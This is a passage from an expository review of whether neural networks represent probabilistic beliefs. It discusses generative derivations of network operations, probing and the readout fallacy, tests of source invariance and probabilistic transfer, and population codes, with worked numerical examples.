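In the simplest version, an image patch depends on a class c, a nuisance variable g such as position or pose, and a switch that is on or off. Each combination of c and g has a template μ, a small picture. If the switch is on, the patch is the template plus random noise with variance σ², and if it is off, the patch is only noise.

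1. With bell-shaped noise, the log-probability of patch I under a template, minus its log-probability under noise alone, is w · I + b, where w = μ/σ² and b = −|μ|²/(2σ²). This is a weighted sum plus a bias.
2. The procedure keeps the more probable setting of the switch. If on and off were equally probable beforehand, the result is w · I + b or zero, whichever is larger. This is a ReLU.
3. If the nuisance variable is position, the templates are copies of one template at different places. Comparing all of them with the image is a convolution, and keeping the best match is max pooling, an operation that passes on only the largest activation in a neighbourhood.

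Patel and colleagues then stack such models, so that a class produces an abstract template, which produces more detailed templates, and so on down to pixels. Inference runs in the opposite direction and repeats the three steps at each layer. On this reading, a hidden activation has a probabilistic meaning. It measures how much better the best available explanation accounts for part of the image than a blank does.

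That is still not a posterior, because the posterior for a class adds up the probabilities of all the explanations that involve it, while the procedure keeps only the largest. Suppose a bump could produce a picture under one lighting condition, with a joint probability of 0.3, and a dent could produce it under four, with a joint probability of 0.1 each. The most probable single explanation is a bump, but the dent explanations add up to 0.4, so the posterior for a bump is only 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

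Patel and colleagues justify keeping only the largest term by letting the noise shrink to zero, so that one explanation is far more likely than any other. This assumption excludes the ambiguous cases that make the question interesting. Our disc has two explanations that fit it equally well, and reducing the noise will not make either one more likely. Patel and colleagues also say that accounting properly for uncertainty would require a "soft" version of their learning algorithm, which they leave for later work. Lippl and colleagues similarly exclude representations of only the most probable value from their definition of probabilistic representation, because a single value contains no range.

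The last step of the derivation weakens it further. In the generative model, the template determines both the weights and the biases, so b must equal −σ²|w|²/2. Ordinary networks don't have this constraint. To match them, Patel and colleagues drop it and let the weights and biases take any values, which they call a discriminative relaxation. They point out that this gives the network more freedom when the training data violate the model's assumptions. But after training without the constraint, the weights need not be templates, and the activations need not be log-probabilities under any model of images. *A Bayesian Perspective of Convolutional Neural Networks through a Deconvolutional Generative Model* (2018) also equates a network's forward pass with finding the most probable hidden variables and removes the constraints.

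Patel and colleagues tested a prediction of the framework. If networks infer nuisance variables while identifying objects, then a network trained only to name objects should still contain information about their location, pose and lighting. They trained a network on rendered images of objects such as cars and cats, and found that a linear decoder could recover this information. This supports the claim that the network contains the information, but it doesn't show whether the network has inferred how probable each pose is or has merely kept track of the pose.

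### Layers as Gibbs distributions

Lan and Barner (2019), in *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning*, make a more sweeping proposal, which needs no particular architecture. They treat the activations in a layer as defining a Gibbs distribution, a form borrowed from physics in which a state's probability depends exponentially on its energy. If unit k has activation g(k), its energy is −g(k) and its probability is

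p(k) = exp(g(k)) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one.

This construction can't fail, because every list of numbers has a Gibbs distribution. The formula is softmax again, applied to hidden units instead of logits. It is also unclear what outcomes the distribution describes. Class labels are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should add up to one, but different hidden units may respond to features that appear in the same picture, such as a bright edge and a curve. Lan and Barner themselves write that hidden layers only supply the energy function and do not directly form the distribution.

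They then divide the network in two, arguing that the earlier layers model a prior and the later ones a likelihood. Their prior is the probability of an image, and their likelihood is the probability of a label given an image. Unlike the prior and likelihood in a model of perception, neither involves a scene cause such as the light. They also say that a deep network has no clear boundary between the two parts.

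To test the proposal, Lan and Barner made pictures of handwritten digits whose pixel values followed a known bell curve and trained a small convolutional network on them. They then compared a histogram of the network's first-layer activations with the curve. For one test picture, the KL divergence between the curve and the histogram was 0.83, which they considered very close. But the histogram of the picture's own pixels was closer, at 0.62. In a network trained on random labels, another picture gave 0.60 for the first layer and 0.81 for the pixels. Lan and Barner conclude that this network had also learned an accurate prior. A simpler explanation is that small filters applied to bell-shaped pixel values tend to produce bell-shaped results. Either way, a histogram of one picture's activations describes how the numbers vary across the picture, not how probable the picture is according to the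 network's later computations.

### Recovering the value of a scene cause

A more promising line of work proves results about what classifiers learn, without reinterpreting their arithmetic. Reizinger and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a network trained only on class labels must recover the underlying properties of the scene.

They describe each image by a list z of latent factors, which are unlabelled properties such as an object's position or size. Each class has a central point v in the space of factors, and the factors of its images cluster around that point with a tightness κ. An unknown process then turns z into an image, and no two settings of z ever produce the same image. If the classes are equally common, the log odds between classes j and k are

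κ (v(j) − v(k)) · z

When a network's outputs are correct, its log odds are linear both in z and in its last-layer activations h. With enough classes pointing in enough different directions, this is possible only if h is a linear function of z. A network at the minimum of its loss has therefore recovered every factor, up to the kind of mixing in the table above.

Reizinger and colleagues tested this on simulated data. With five factors and 100 classes, a linear function of the activations accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the factors. With twenty factors the figure was 82.1 per cent, and with five factors but much tighter clusters it was 65.5 per cent. They also trained networks to name the object in rendered pictures, then looked in the activations for properties absent from the labels. In one set of coloured shapes, the correlation between the true viewing angle and the best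 linear prediction of it was 0.04 using raw pixels and 0.93 using a convolutional network's activations. In photographs of objects held by a robot arm, the correlation for vertical position was 0.71. Results on ImageNet were mostly well above chance, but the true factors behind those photographs are unknown, and some properties, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, could be predicted just as well from an untrained network.

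The result about classifiers is much stronger than anything the derivations show, but a network can recover a factor's value without encoding a distribution over it. For example, if a sharp photograph and a blurred one both show a head turned 30 degrees to the left, an activation of 30 would be an excellent estimate of the angle in both cases. But the activation would be the same even though the posterior over angles is narrow for the sharp photograph and wide for the blurred one.

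The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that no two scenes ever produce the same image. Each image then has only one possible scene behind it, so the posterior over z puts all its probability on a single point, and the only uncertainty is about which class that z belongs to. A disc that could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below violates this assumption. For an image like that, the class posterior is an average over all the scenes that could have produced it, and many different distributions over scenes have the same average. Correct class probabilities therefore would not determine which of those distributions the network had encoded, if any.

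Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, make the same objection to an earlier theorem of this type. Blurred images, partly hidden objects and 2D views of 3D objects could each come from several scenes, so the best a network can do is output a posterior over the factors. Their network therefore outputs, for each image, the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over the factors and a number for how concentrated that distribution is. They train it on pairs of similar or dissimilar images, using a loss that averages over samples from the distribution. They prove that at the minimum of this loss both the centre and the concentration are correct, up to a rotation of the space of factors.

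In a simulation with known posteriors, the predicted concentrations for ambiguous images had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true values. For clearer images, the correlation fell to 0.64 and the network was overconfident. On small photographs with fifty human labels each, predicted uncertainty had a correlation of 0.68 with how much of the picture the experimenters had cropped away, but only 0.29 with how much people disagreed about the label.

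This shows that a trained network can encode a distribution over scene causes, but not that ordinary classifiers do, because here the designers set aside a number for the uncertainty and chose a loss that depends on that number. The proof also covers only posteriors with a single peak, so it leaves out the disc, where the posterior over the direction of the light has one peak above and another below.

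### When the posterior is there by design

Variational autoencoders, or VAEs, make a useful contrast with classifiers because nobody has to guess which of their numbers are meant to be probabilities. A VAE has two parts. The decoder is a generative model, with a stated prior p(z) over latent variables and a network that turns z into a distribution over images. The encoder is a network that takes an image and outputs the parameters of an approximate posterior q(z | x), usually a mean and a variance for each latent variable. Training minimises

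− average of log p(x | z) over samples from q(z | x) + β × KL divergence from p(z) to q(z | x)

The first term is small when the decoder can reconstruct the image from latent values sampled from q. The second keeps q close to the prior, and β sets the balance between the two.

A network designed to represent a posterior may still represent it inaccurately. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in networks that learn to do inference: the permitted family of distributions may not include the true posterior, and the encoder may fail to find the best member of the family, particularly for inputs that are rare in training.

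The first error can be severe even for the disc. VAEs commonly treat the latent variables as independent of one another once the image is given, but when the disc is brighter at the top, shape and light direction each determine the other. The true posterior gives 0.8 to a bump lit from above, 0.2 to a dent lit from below, and nothing to the other two pairings. If an approximation with independent parts assigned 0.8 to "bump" and 0.8 to "above", it would give 0.16 to a bump lit from below, which cannot produce this picture. The loss puts an unlimited penalty on impossible explanations, so the best approximation with independent parts assigns a probability of 1 to a bump lit from above.

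In *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) found a failure that has more to do with the generative model. They varied the contrast of natural images. An image with no contrast carries no information, so its posterior should equal the prior. As contrast rises, the posterior means should move away from the prior and from one another, and the posterior variances should shrink. In a standard VAE, the means changed as expected, but the variances did not.

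A model with one latent variable shows how this can happen. Suppose z has a bell-shaped prior with a variance of 1, and the image is az plus noise with variance σ². The exact posterior variance is

σ² / (σ² + a²)

The image x does not appear in this formula, so the posterior variance is the same for a blank image and a vivid one, and a perfect encoder would reproduce this. The formula does not apply exactly to the VAE that Catoni and colleagues trained on natural images, because its prior had a different shape, but they too blame a mismatch between the assumed latent variables and the statistics of real images.

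Their remedy, the Explaining-Away VAE, adds one latent variable that multiplies the decoder's whole output. Call it r. In the one-variable model, with r known, the posterior variance becomes σ² / (σ² + r²a²). Taking a = 1 and σ² = 0.25 gives these values:

| Scale r | Posterior variance without r | Posterior variance with r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

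At low contrast the variance now returns to almost 1, the prior variance, and at high contrast it shrinks. Catoni and colleagues report that the extra variable restored the expected behaviour on natural images and corrected faulty uncertainty on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They could diagnose the fault because a VAE's design specifies which numbers are the posterior variances, whereas an ordinary classifier's design assigns no such meaning to its hidden units.

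## Why is decoding a posterior from activations not enough?

An ordinary classifier has no numbers set aside for a posterior, so anyone who suspects that it holds one has to search its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a separate model that learns to predict some quantity from the activations. Even if a probe recovers the correct posterior from a hidden layer for many images, this does not show that the layer represents the posterior, because the probe could do just as well if the layer held only a copy of the image.

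### What a probe measures

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs many pictures through it and records the activations h in one layer. Each picture comes with a correct answer, such as "bump" or "dent". The simplest probe, a linear probe, computes

p(answer | h) = softmax(V h + c)

Training adjusts the probe's weights V and c to lower the cross-entropy loss and keeps the network's weights fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on images it was not trained on.

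When the true posterior is known, a probe can be trained to predict it instead of the answer. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) did this with small networks, generating the inputs themselves so that they could compute the posterior with Bayes' rule. They divided the range of possible answers into between 209 and 300 bins and trained probes to match the probability of every bin, using KL divergence as the loss. A probe that succeeds captures the whole shape of the posterior, not just its mean and variance.

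Probes can find patterns that no single unit shows. In the earlier example of the mixed units u + m and u − m, neither unit tracked the probability of a bump, but a linear probe that gives each a weight of one half recovers the log odds exactly. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the information is present somewhere in the layer. Low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings.

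A more powerful probe may succeed by solving the problem itself rather than reading the answer from the activations. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes Hewitt and Liang's check, which compares the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task, such as predicting arbitrary labels. A probe that does well on both probably succeeds because of its own capacity. Researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be, according to the same paper.

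Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that part of the disagreement comes from using probes for different purposes. A flexible probe is better for measuring how much information a layer contains. But a probe meant to model how the next layer reads that information should be no more powerful than that layer, which usually means the probe should compute a weighted sum.

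### The readout fallacy

Kalburge and Lengyel use the name "readout fallacy" for inferring that activations represent a posterior from the fact that a decoder can compute one from them. The raw image is the clearest counterexample. A strong enough decoder would do at least as well on the pixels as on any later layer, but a list of pixel brightnesses is not a belief about shape. The decoder would do as well because the network computes every layer from the pixels, so no layer can contain more information about the scene than they do. Pohl and colleagues cite the general theorem, the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information about its source.

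Using only linear probes doesn't remove the problem. On the toy discs, the difference in brightness between the top and bottom halves is a weighted sum of pixels, so a linear probe can compute it and rescale it to the exact log odds of a bump.

The right scale depends on how often light comes from above, which the probe learned from its training labels. If we trained another probe on discs lit from above 95 per cent of the time, it would output a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.8 for the same pixels, so the two outputs can't both be what the pixels represent.

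A performance test can mislead in the same way. Kalburge and Lengyel discuss an experiment by Orhan and Ma in which a network learned to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues. Orhan and Ma froze its hidden layer and attached it to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which requires giving more weight to the more reliable ones, so the frozen layer seemed to encode uncertainty. But Kalburge and Lengyel point out that the larger network would do equally well with a "copycat" layer that merely passed on the first two cues, because later layers could compute the reliabilities from those cues. They therefore also require minimality, which means that the activations keep no information about the input beyond what is needed to specify the posterior.

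Neuroscientists make similar inferences from brain recordings. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the underlying assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents.

### Uncertainty or contrast?

Lippl and colleagues trace the difficulty to two separate problems. One, which they call representational indeterminacy, arises because uncertainty usually correlates with some visible property of the image, so it is hard to tell whether an activation represents the uncertainty or the property.

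Suppose a network estimates the tilt of a striped pattern in pictures that vary in contrast. Faint stripes are harder to judge, so the posterior over tilt gets wider as contrast falls. A probe could therefore get the posterior's width from an activation that tracks contrast, and combine it with an activation that tracks tilt to reconstruct the whole distribution. But as Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs about the world, whereas contrast is a property of the picture.

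Keeping the contrast constant may not be enough to separate uncertainty from contrast. In a 2020 experiment on monkeys, Walker and others found that activity in the primary visual cortex carried information about the animal's uncertainty even across trials with the same contrast. Lippl and colleagues reply that a monkey's estimate of the contrast can vary across such trials, so the neurons might have been tracking that estimate.

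As a remedy, Lippl and colleagues propose varying uncertainty in more than one way and looking for source invariance, meaning that the network encodes equal uncertainty the same way whatever caused it. Suppose we also add random noise to the pixels, and the standard deviation of the posterior over tilt is 2 degrees × noise / contrast.

| Contrast | Noise | Standard deviation of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
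| 1 | 1 | 2° |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4° |
| 1 | 2 | 4° |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8° |

The faint, clean picture and the vivid, noisy one both leave an uncertainty of 4 degrees, so an activation that represents uncertainty should be the same for both. An activation that tracks contrast would differ between them, but it would be the same for the two vivid pictures, even though one leaves twice as much uncertainty as the other. Lippl and colleagues consider uncertainty the simplest interpretation of an activation if it is the same whenever the uncertainty is the same and nobody can decode from it whether low contrast or noise caused the uncertainty.

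Many layers will contain some information about both uncertainty and its sources. For these layers, Lippl and colleagues suggest training a decoder on one source of uncertainty and testing it on another. In the example, we could train a decoder to predict the typical size of the network's errors from its activations, using only pictures with a noise level of 1, and then test it on the vivid picture with a noise level of 2. The decoder will predict errors of about 2 degrees if it relies on a code for contrast, and about 4 degrees if it relies on a code for uncertainty.

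Lippl and colleagues also require feature specificity, meaning that the uncertainty must be about a particular feature. An activation that represents uncertainty about the tilt of stripes should not change when only their colour becomes harder to judge. If it does, it may indicate only that something in the picture is unclear.

These tests work only if the level of uncertainty varies. If a system's estimates of distance always had a margin of 10 per cent, we could not tell whether it represented that whole range or a single distance to which later stages add the margin. Lippl and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory because they are untestable. The toy disc is one such case because its posterior is always 0.8 to 0.2 in one direction or the other. To test a network for beliefs about discs, we would need pictures that leave different amounts of doubt, for example because shadows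 give partial clues to the direction of the light.

### Almost any rule is Bayesian under some assumptions

An activation can represent uncertainty without being part of a probability calculation. The other problem that Lippl and colleagues identify is model indeterminacy, which already arose for a single sigmoid unit. They illustrate it with a rule of thumb for estimating the speed of a car. Let a be a positive number that grows as the measurement becomes less certain:

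estimate = a/(1 + a) × usual speed + 1/(1 + a) × measured speed

If cars on this road usually travel at 30 miles per hour and the measurement is 40, the estimate is 38 when a is 0.25 and 32 when a is 4. Someone who had never heard of probability could arrive at this rule by common sense.

The rule is also an exact piece of Bayesian inference. Take a bell-shaped prior centred on the usual speed, and a bell-shaped measurement error whose variance is a times that of the prior. If we measure variance in units of the prior's variance, the log posterior for speed s is, apart from a constant,

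−(s − usual speed)² / 2 − (s − measured speed)² / (2a)

The slope of this expression is zero exactly at the weighted average above, so that is the most probable speed. Changing the rule doesn't help, because we can change the generative model to match. If we replaced a with a² in the weights, the new rule would be Bayesian for measurement error with variance a².

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a general result of this kind, known as the complete class theorem. Roughly, it says that a decision rule agrees with Bayesian inference under some prior unless another rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. The shaded discs give a small example. There are four fixed ways to answer "bump" or "dent" according to which end of the disc is brighter. When light comes from above 80 per cent of the time, they compare as follows:

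| Rule | Error rate on bumps | Error rate on dents | When the rule is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bump" if the top is brighter, otherwise "dent" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 to 80 per cent of shapes are bumps |
| Always "bump" | 0 | 1 | At least 80 per cent are bumps |
| Always "dent" | 1 | 0 | At most 20 per cent are bumps |
| "Dent" if the top is brighter, otherwise "bump" | 0.8 | 0.8 | Never |

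Always answering "bump" ignores the image, but it is the best Bayesian policy for an observer who expects at least four in five shapes to be bumps. Showing that a network's behaviour fits Bayes' rule under some prior therefore rules out very little.

Lippl and colleagues argue that a correct generative model is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilistic inference. It isn't necessary because statisticians draw probabilistic inferences from models they know to be wrong, and a pedestrian used to city traffic could reason well from a prior that is wrong for country roads. It isn't sufficient because a flexible enough learning system can learn the optimal response to each input without computing any probabilities, like the two-entry table for the discs. Requiring a correct model seems more promising for trained networks than for animals in the wild, because the distribution of the training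 images provides a standard of correctness, but both objections still apply.

### Using the same belief on a new task

Lippl and colleagues consider consistency across tasks the distinguishing feature of probability. A system that has a probability distribution over some quantity can use it for many tasks, and probability theory specifies what the answer should be in each. A heuristic that works on one task doesn't specify what the answer should be on others.

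They turn this into a test, which they call probabilistic transfer:

1. Researchers use the system's behaviour on one task to work out which generative model it could be using.
2. The system learns a second task at a limited range of uncertainty.
3. Researchers test it on the second task at new levels of uncertainty and compare its answers with those that the generative model from the first task predicts.

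Take a system that represents a quantity x by a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It learns to output f(x) = x², but only from examples in which x is certain. In these examples σ is zero, so the correct answer is μ². Then we give it cases where x is uncertain and penalise the squared error of its answers. The best answer is now the expected value of x². By definition, the variance σ² is the expected value of x² minus the square of the mean, so

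E[x²] = μ² + σ²

The table compares this with two other rules when μ is 3.

| σ | Average over the distribution: μ² + σ² | Ignore uncertainty: μ² | An arbitrary correction: μ² + σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 12 |

All three rules fit the training examples perfectly, because σ was always zero. The examples give no evidence that σ should affect the answer, or that it should be squared. If the system answers 10, 13 and 18 without further training, those answers are hard to explain unless it averages over a distribution. We need to test several values of σ, because the arbitrary correction also gives 10 when σ is 1.

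Success with more functions makes a non-probabilistic explanation less plausible. If x is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both equal to 1, the expected value of exp(x) is exp(μ + σ²/2), or about 4.48. Lippl and colleagues call this kind of averaging marginalisation. They accept one other computation as a test, change of variables, which converts a distribution over x into a distribution over a function of x. The most probable value of exp(x) is exp(μ − σ²), or 1. A system that simply applied the function to the mean would get 2.72, which is wrong for both.

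A test of whether a system uses uncertainty must include new levels of uncertainty, not just new values of μ. If σ is always 1, a system that averages x² will answer μ² + 1, but so will a system that has no representation of uncertainty and has learned to compute μ² + 1.

Lippl and colleagues also describe how to run such a test on people. Participants judge whether an arrow points clockwise or anticlockwise of a striped pattern, which low contrast or noise makes hard to see. They can decline to answer in return for a smaller, guaranteed reward, and experimenters infer from their choices how certain they are about each kind of picture. The rewards then change so that, for example, a correct "clockwise" earns 3 points, a correct "anticlockwise" earns 1, and declining is no longer an option. Participants practise with the new rewards only on clear pictures, for which the more likely answer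 also earns more on average. They are then tested on faint pictures. If the probability of "clockwise" is 0.4, that answer earns an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, against 0.6 for "anticlockwise", so participants who use the probability should choose "clockwise" even though it is less likely to be correct.

There is some evidence that people can do this. Lippl and colleagues cite an experiment by Whiteley and Sahani (2008) in which people judged the position of visual patterns and took unequal rewards into account almost optimally, without the immediate feedback they would need to learn the task from scratch. The experiment also belongs to related work on Bayesian transfer, in which researchers replace the prior, likelihood or reward.

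### Why finding the most probable value is not a test

Many Bayesian models of perception output only the most probable value, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Suppose a system estimates a car's speed s from a sound a and a sight v, and the two cues are conditionally independent given the speed. The most probable speed is the one that maximises

log p(s) + log p(a | s) + log p(v | s)

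Researchers could measure how the system responds to each cue alone and then predict how it will respond to both together, but a correct prediction would not show that the system represents probabilities. The formula behind that prediction also describes a system that gives each speed one score for how well it fits the sound and another for how well it fits the sight, adds them, subtracts a penalty for unusual speeds and picks the speed with the highest total. This description makes the same predictions on every task without using probability.

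Conversely, almost any loss function L becomes a negative log-probability if we define probabilities proportional to exp(−L). If computing a most probable value were enough to make a system probabilistic, nearly every system that optimises something would count. Lippl and colleagues accept that finding this value can be a probabilistic computation, and object only to using it as evidence of one. The answer μ² + σ² is better evidence because it depends on the width of the distribution as well as the position of its peak.

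An experiment can have this problem even if it asks for an average. Sato and Kording (2014) tested whether people could combine a prior and a likelihood that they had learned but never seen together. Both were bell-shaped, and the score depended on squared error, so the best answer was the mean of the posterior. The mean of a bell-shaped distribution is also its most probable value, so Lippl and colleagues do not count the result as probabilistic transfer. Asking for the expected value of a linear function has the same weakness, since the expected value of 2x is twice the mean of x, whatever the uncertainty.

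### Four dimensions of representation

Walker and colleagues use four criteria (sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality) to evaluate claims that brain activity represents uncertainty. Pohl and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later gave formulas for the first three. They developed the framework for brains but think it also applies naturally to artificial networks.

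Let s be the feature that the activations r are supposed to represent, and n some other feature. The entropy H(s) measures how much s varies, and H(r | s) measures how much r still varies once s is known. The mutual information I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing r reduces the entropy of s. Then

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

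All three range from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high if r reveals s, and specificity is high if most of the variation in r reflects s. Invariance is high if r does not depend on n once s is fixed.

We can calculate these for the striped patterns by letting s be the standard deviation of the posterior and n the contrast. If the four combinations of contrast and noise are equally common, three possible codes get the following scores:

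| What the activations encode | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Contrast and noise, separately | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the posterior | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(For the posterior's standard deviation, the invariance of 1 assumes a trace of unrelated variation in the activations. Without any, the formula divides zero by zero.)

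A code that keeps contrast and noise separately has perfect sensitivity, because the two together determine the uncertainty. A probe's success measures only sensitivity, so it cannot distinguish this code from one that represents the uncertainty itself. Concluding from that success that the network represents uncertainty is the readout fallacy. The probe's result is also only a lower bound on sensitivity, since a better probe might extract more.

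Pohl and colleagues also define conditional versions of sensitivity and specificity, which hold the other feature fixed. Conditional sensitivity is I(s; r | n) / H(s | n). It is zero for the contrast code, because once we know the contrast, the code adds no information about uncertainty. In 2023, Walker and colleagues used "specificity" for roughly this idea, that activity should still track uncertainty when a confounding feature stays the same.

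The scores depend on which other features the researchers include. Pohl and colleagues imagine searching for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe. Neurons that respond to colour will appear to represent ripeness unless the researchers also test apples that are green when ripe. Similarly, activations that are invariant to contrast may not be invariant to blur.

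### Changing the activations

Functionality means that later processing uses the activations as its source of information about the feature. Statistical measures cannot establish this, because use is a causal relation. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area that only receives spillover from the neurons that represent an apple's ripeness. Its activity would correlate with both the ripeness and the decision to eat the apple, although it plays no part in that decision. Artificial networks can also contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls "leftover" information, which an earlier stage of processing produced and no later stage uses.

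Strong evidence that a system uses some activity comes from changing that activity while keeping the stimulus and the task the same. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Salzman and others electrically stimulated neurons that preferred a particular direction of motion. The stimulation biased reports of the perceived motion towards that direction. In an artificial network, researchers can overwrite any activation.

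Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with interventions in a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An additional token gathers information for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained a twelve-layer transformer to count black squares and rectangles until it made no errors. Then they made pairs of pictures, such as a picture of two objects and the same picture with one removed, ran the network on both, and copied a token's activations from one run into the other. Separately, they trained linear probes to read the number of objects from the tokens.

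The probes and the interventions often gave conflicting results. In the final layers, probes could read the count from an object's token with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that token no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on these tokens, but copying an object's token from the two-object picture to the matching object in the one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. Probes could read the count from the additional token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing it changed the answer only in the final layers.

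Huang and Chang found this pattern across 20 pairs of pictures. Their results show that a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the network's answer and do poorly on activations that have a large effect. The results do not show how often probes mislead in general, because the study covered one network, very simple images, and a count rather than a degree of uncertainty.

Researchers can also remove the information that a probe relies on and see whether the network performs worse on its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on that information. The removal has to be complete, because the network might otherwise use whatever remains. It also has to be selective, because damage to unrelated information could lower performance too.

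A belief has to affect the output in a way that follows the rules of probability. The robot in the earlier example loses 5 if it treats a dent as a bump and 1 if it treats a bump as a dent, so it should act on "bump" only when the probability of a bump exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. If a pattern of activations represents a probability of 0.8, changing it to the pattern for 0.82 should not affect the robot's choice, but changing it to the pattern for 0.9 should make the robot act on "bump". If the choice changes near 0.83 while the picture stays the same, that would be strong evidence that the robot uses the pattern as a probability.

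The same standard applies to networks with probabilities built in. Lippl and colleagues point out that the posterior in a variational autoencoder may only regularise training, and that other regularisers can work about as well. They conclude that such a posterior is arguably not a probabilistic representation, even though its designers defined it as one.

### Are these standards too strict?

No brain or network is likely to be invariant to every possible cause of uncertainty or to apply every function exactly as probability theory prescribes. Individual neurons in the primary visual cortex, for instance, are not invariant to contrast. A system might also have good reason to keep information that is not needed for the posterior but could be useful for a later task. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for such systems with a category of "weak" probabilistic representation, in which the activations contain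 other details but a linear readout can separate the posterior from them.

Lippl and colleagues reply that both of their criteria come in degrees. A representation of uncertainty about a car's arrival might be invariant to darkness and fog but not to distance and speed. The case for calling it a representation of uncertainty gets stronger with each additional source it is invariant to, especially if the sources have little else in common. A system doesn't have to pass a transfer test for every function, but the more functions it handles and the more accurately it does so, the better the evidence. Pohl and colleagues don't expect perfect accuracy either. Someone who is bad at identifying trees can still represent a tree as a beech.

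The benefits are also gradual, because each additional source of uncertainty that a representation covers leaves less to relearn when the task changes. Lippl and colleagues therefore think that both properties could emerge from learning in small steps, including the gradient descent that trains artificial networks.

This reply answers the objection that the standards are impossible to meet, but it leaves no agreed point at which a representation becomes probabilistic. Two researchers could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a network has beliefs. However, the criteria can distinguish clear cases, such as the code for contrast and noise, which has perfect sensitivity and no invariance.

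It can also be hard to tell why a system failed. If it answers 9 when the correct answer is 13, it may have no representation of uncertainty, or it may have one that later layers never learned to use. Testing the activations for source invariance can help distinguish the two. Either possibility would count against the representation claim.

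## What do networks show when the correct posterior is known?

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for an ordinary photograph, so the clearest tests of the representation claim come from much smaller networks. Most have one hidden layer, and their inputs are simulated responses of sensory neurons instead of pixels. Because the experimenters write the generative model themselves, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct posterior for every input.

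Two groups trained very similar networks on some of the same tasks and reached opposite conclusions. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, concluded that probabilistic inference emerges naturally when a network learns from its errors. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) concluded that the hidden layers mostly recode their inputs.

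### Probabilistic population codes

Both groups start from a theory of how a set of neurons could represent a whole probability distribution. Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) called such a representation a probabilistic population code. A neuron fires a different number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) each time the same stimulus appears, so any pattern of spikes could have come from several stimuli, some more likely to have produced it than others.

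Let r(n) be the number of spikes from neuron n, and f(n, s) the number we would expect from it on average when the stimulus is s. Suppose the neurons vary independently and their counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* gives the likelihood for this case, and adding the log prior turns it into the log posterior:

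log p(s | r) = Σ r(n) log f(n, s) − Σ f(n, s) + log p(s) + constant

If every stimulus produces the same expected number of spikes in total and all stimuli are equally common, the second and third terms are the same for every s. The remaining term is a weighted sum of spike counts, with fixed weights log f(n, s), so the log posterior is linear in the activity.

Suppose three neurons respond most strongly to stripes tilted at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, respectively. Each fires an average of four spikes for its preferred tilt and two for either of the others. Every spike then doubles the probability of that neuron's preferred tilt relative to the other two.

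| Spikes from the three neurons | Probability of 0° | Probability of 60° | Probability of 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 4, 3, 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Doubling all the counts, as in the second row, makes the posterior narrower. Stripes with more contrast produce more spikes, so their tilt is usually less uncertain. The same weights work at any contrast if contrast multiplies all the expected counts by the same factor, called the gain. For example, with expected counts of eight and four, each spike would still double the relative probability of its tilt.

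The last row is the sum of the first and third. If those two patterns came from separate groups of neurons responding to the same stripes, a layer of neurons could compute the correct combined posterior by adding their spikes, because adding the logarithms of likelihoods multiplies the likelihoods.

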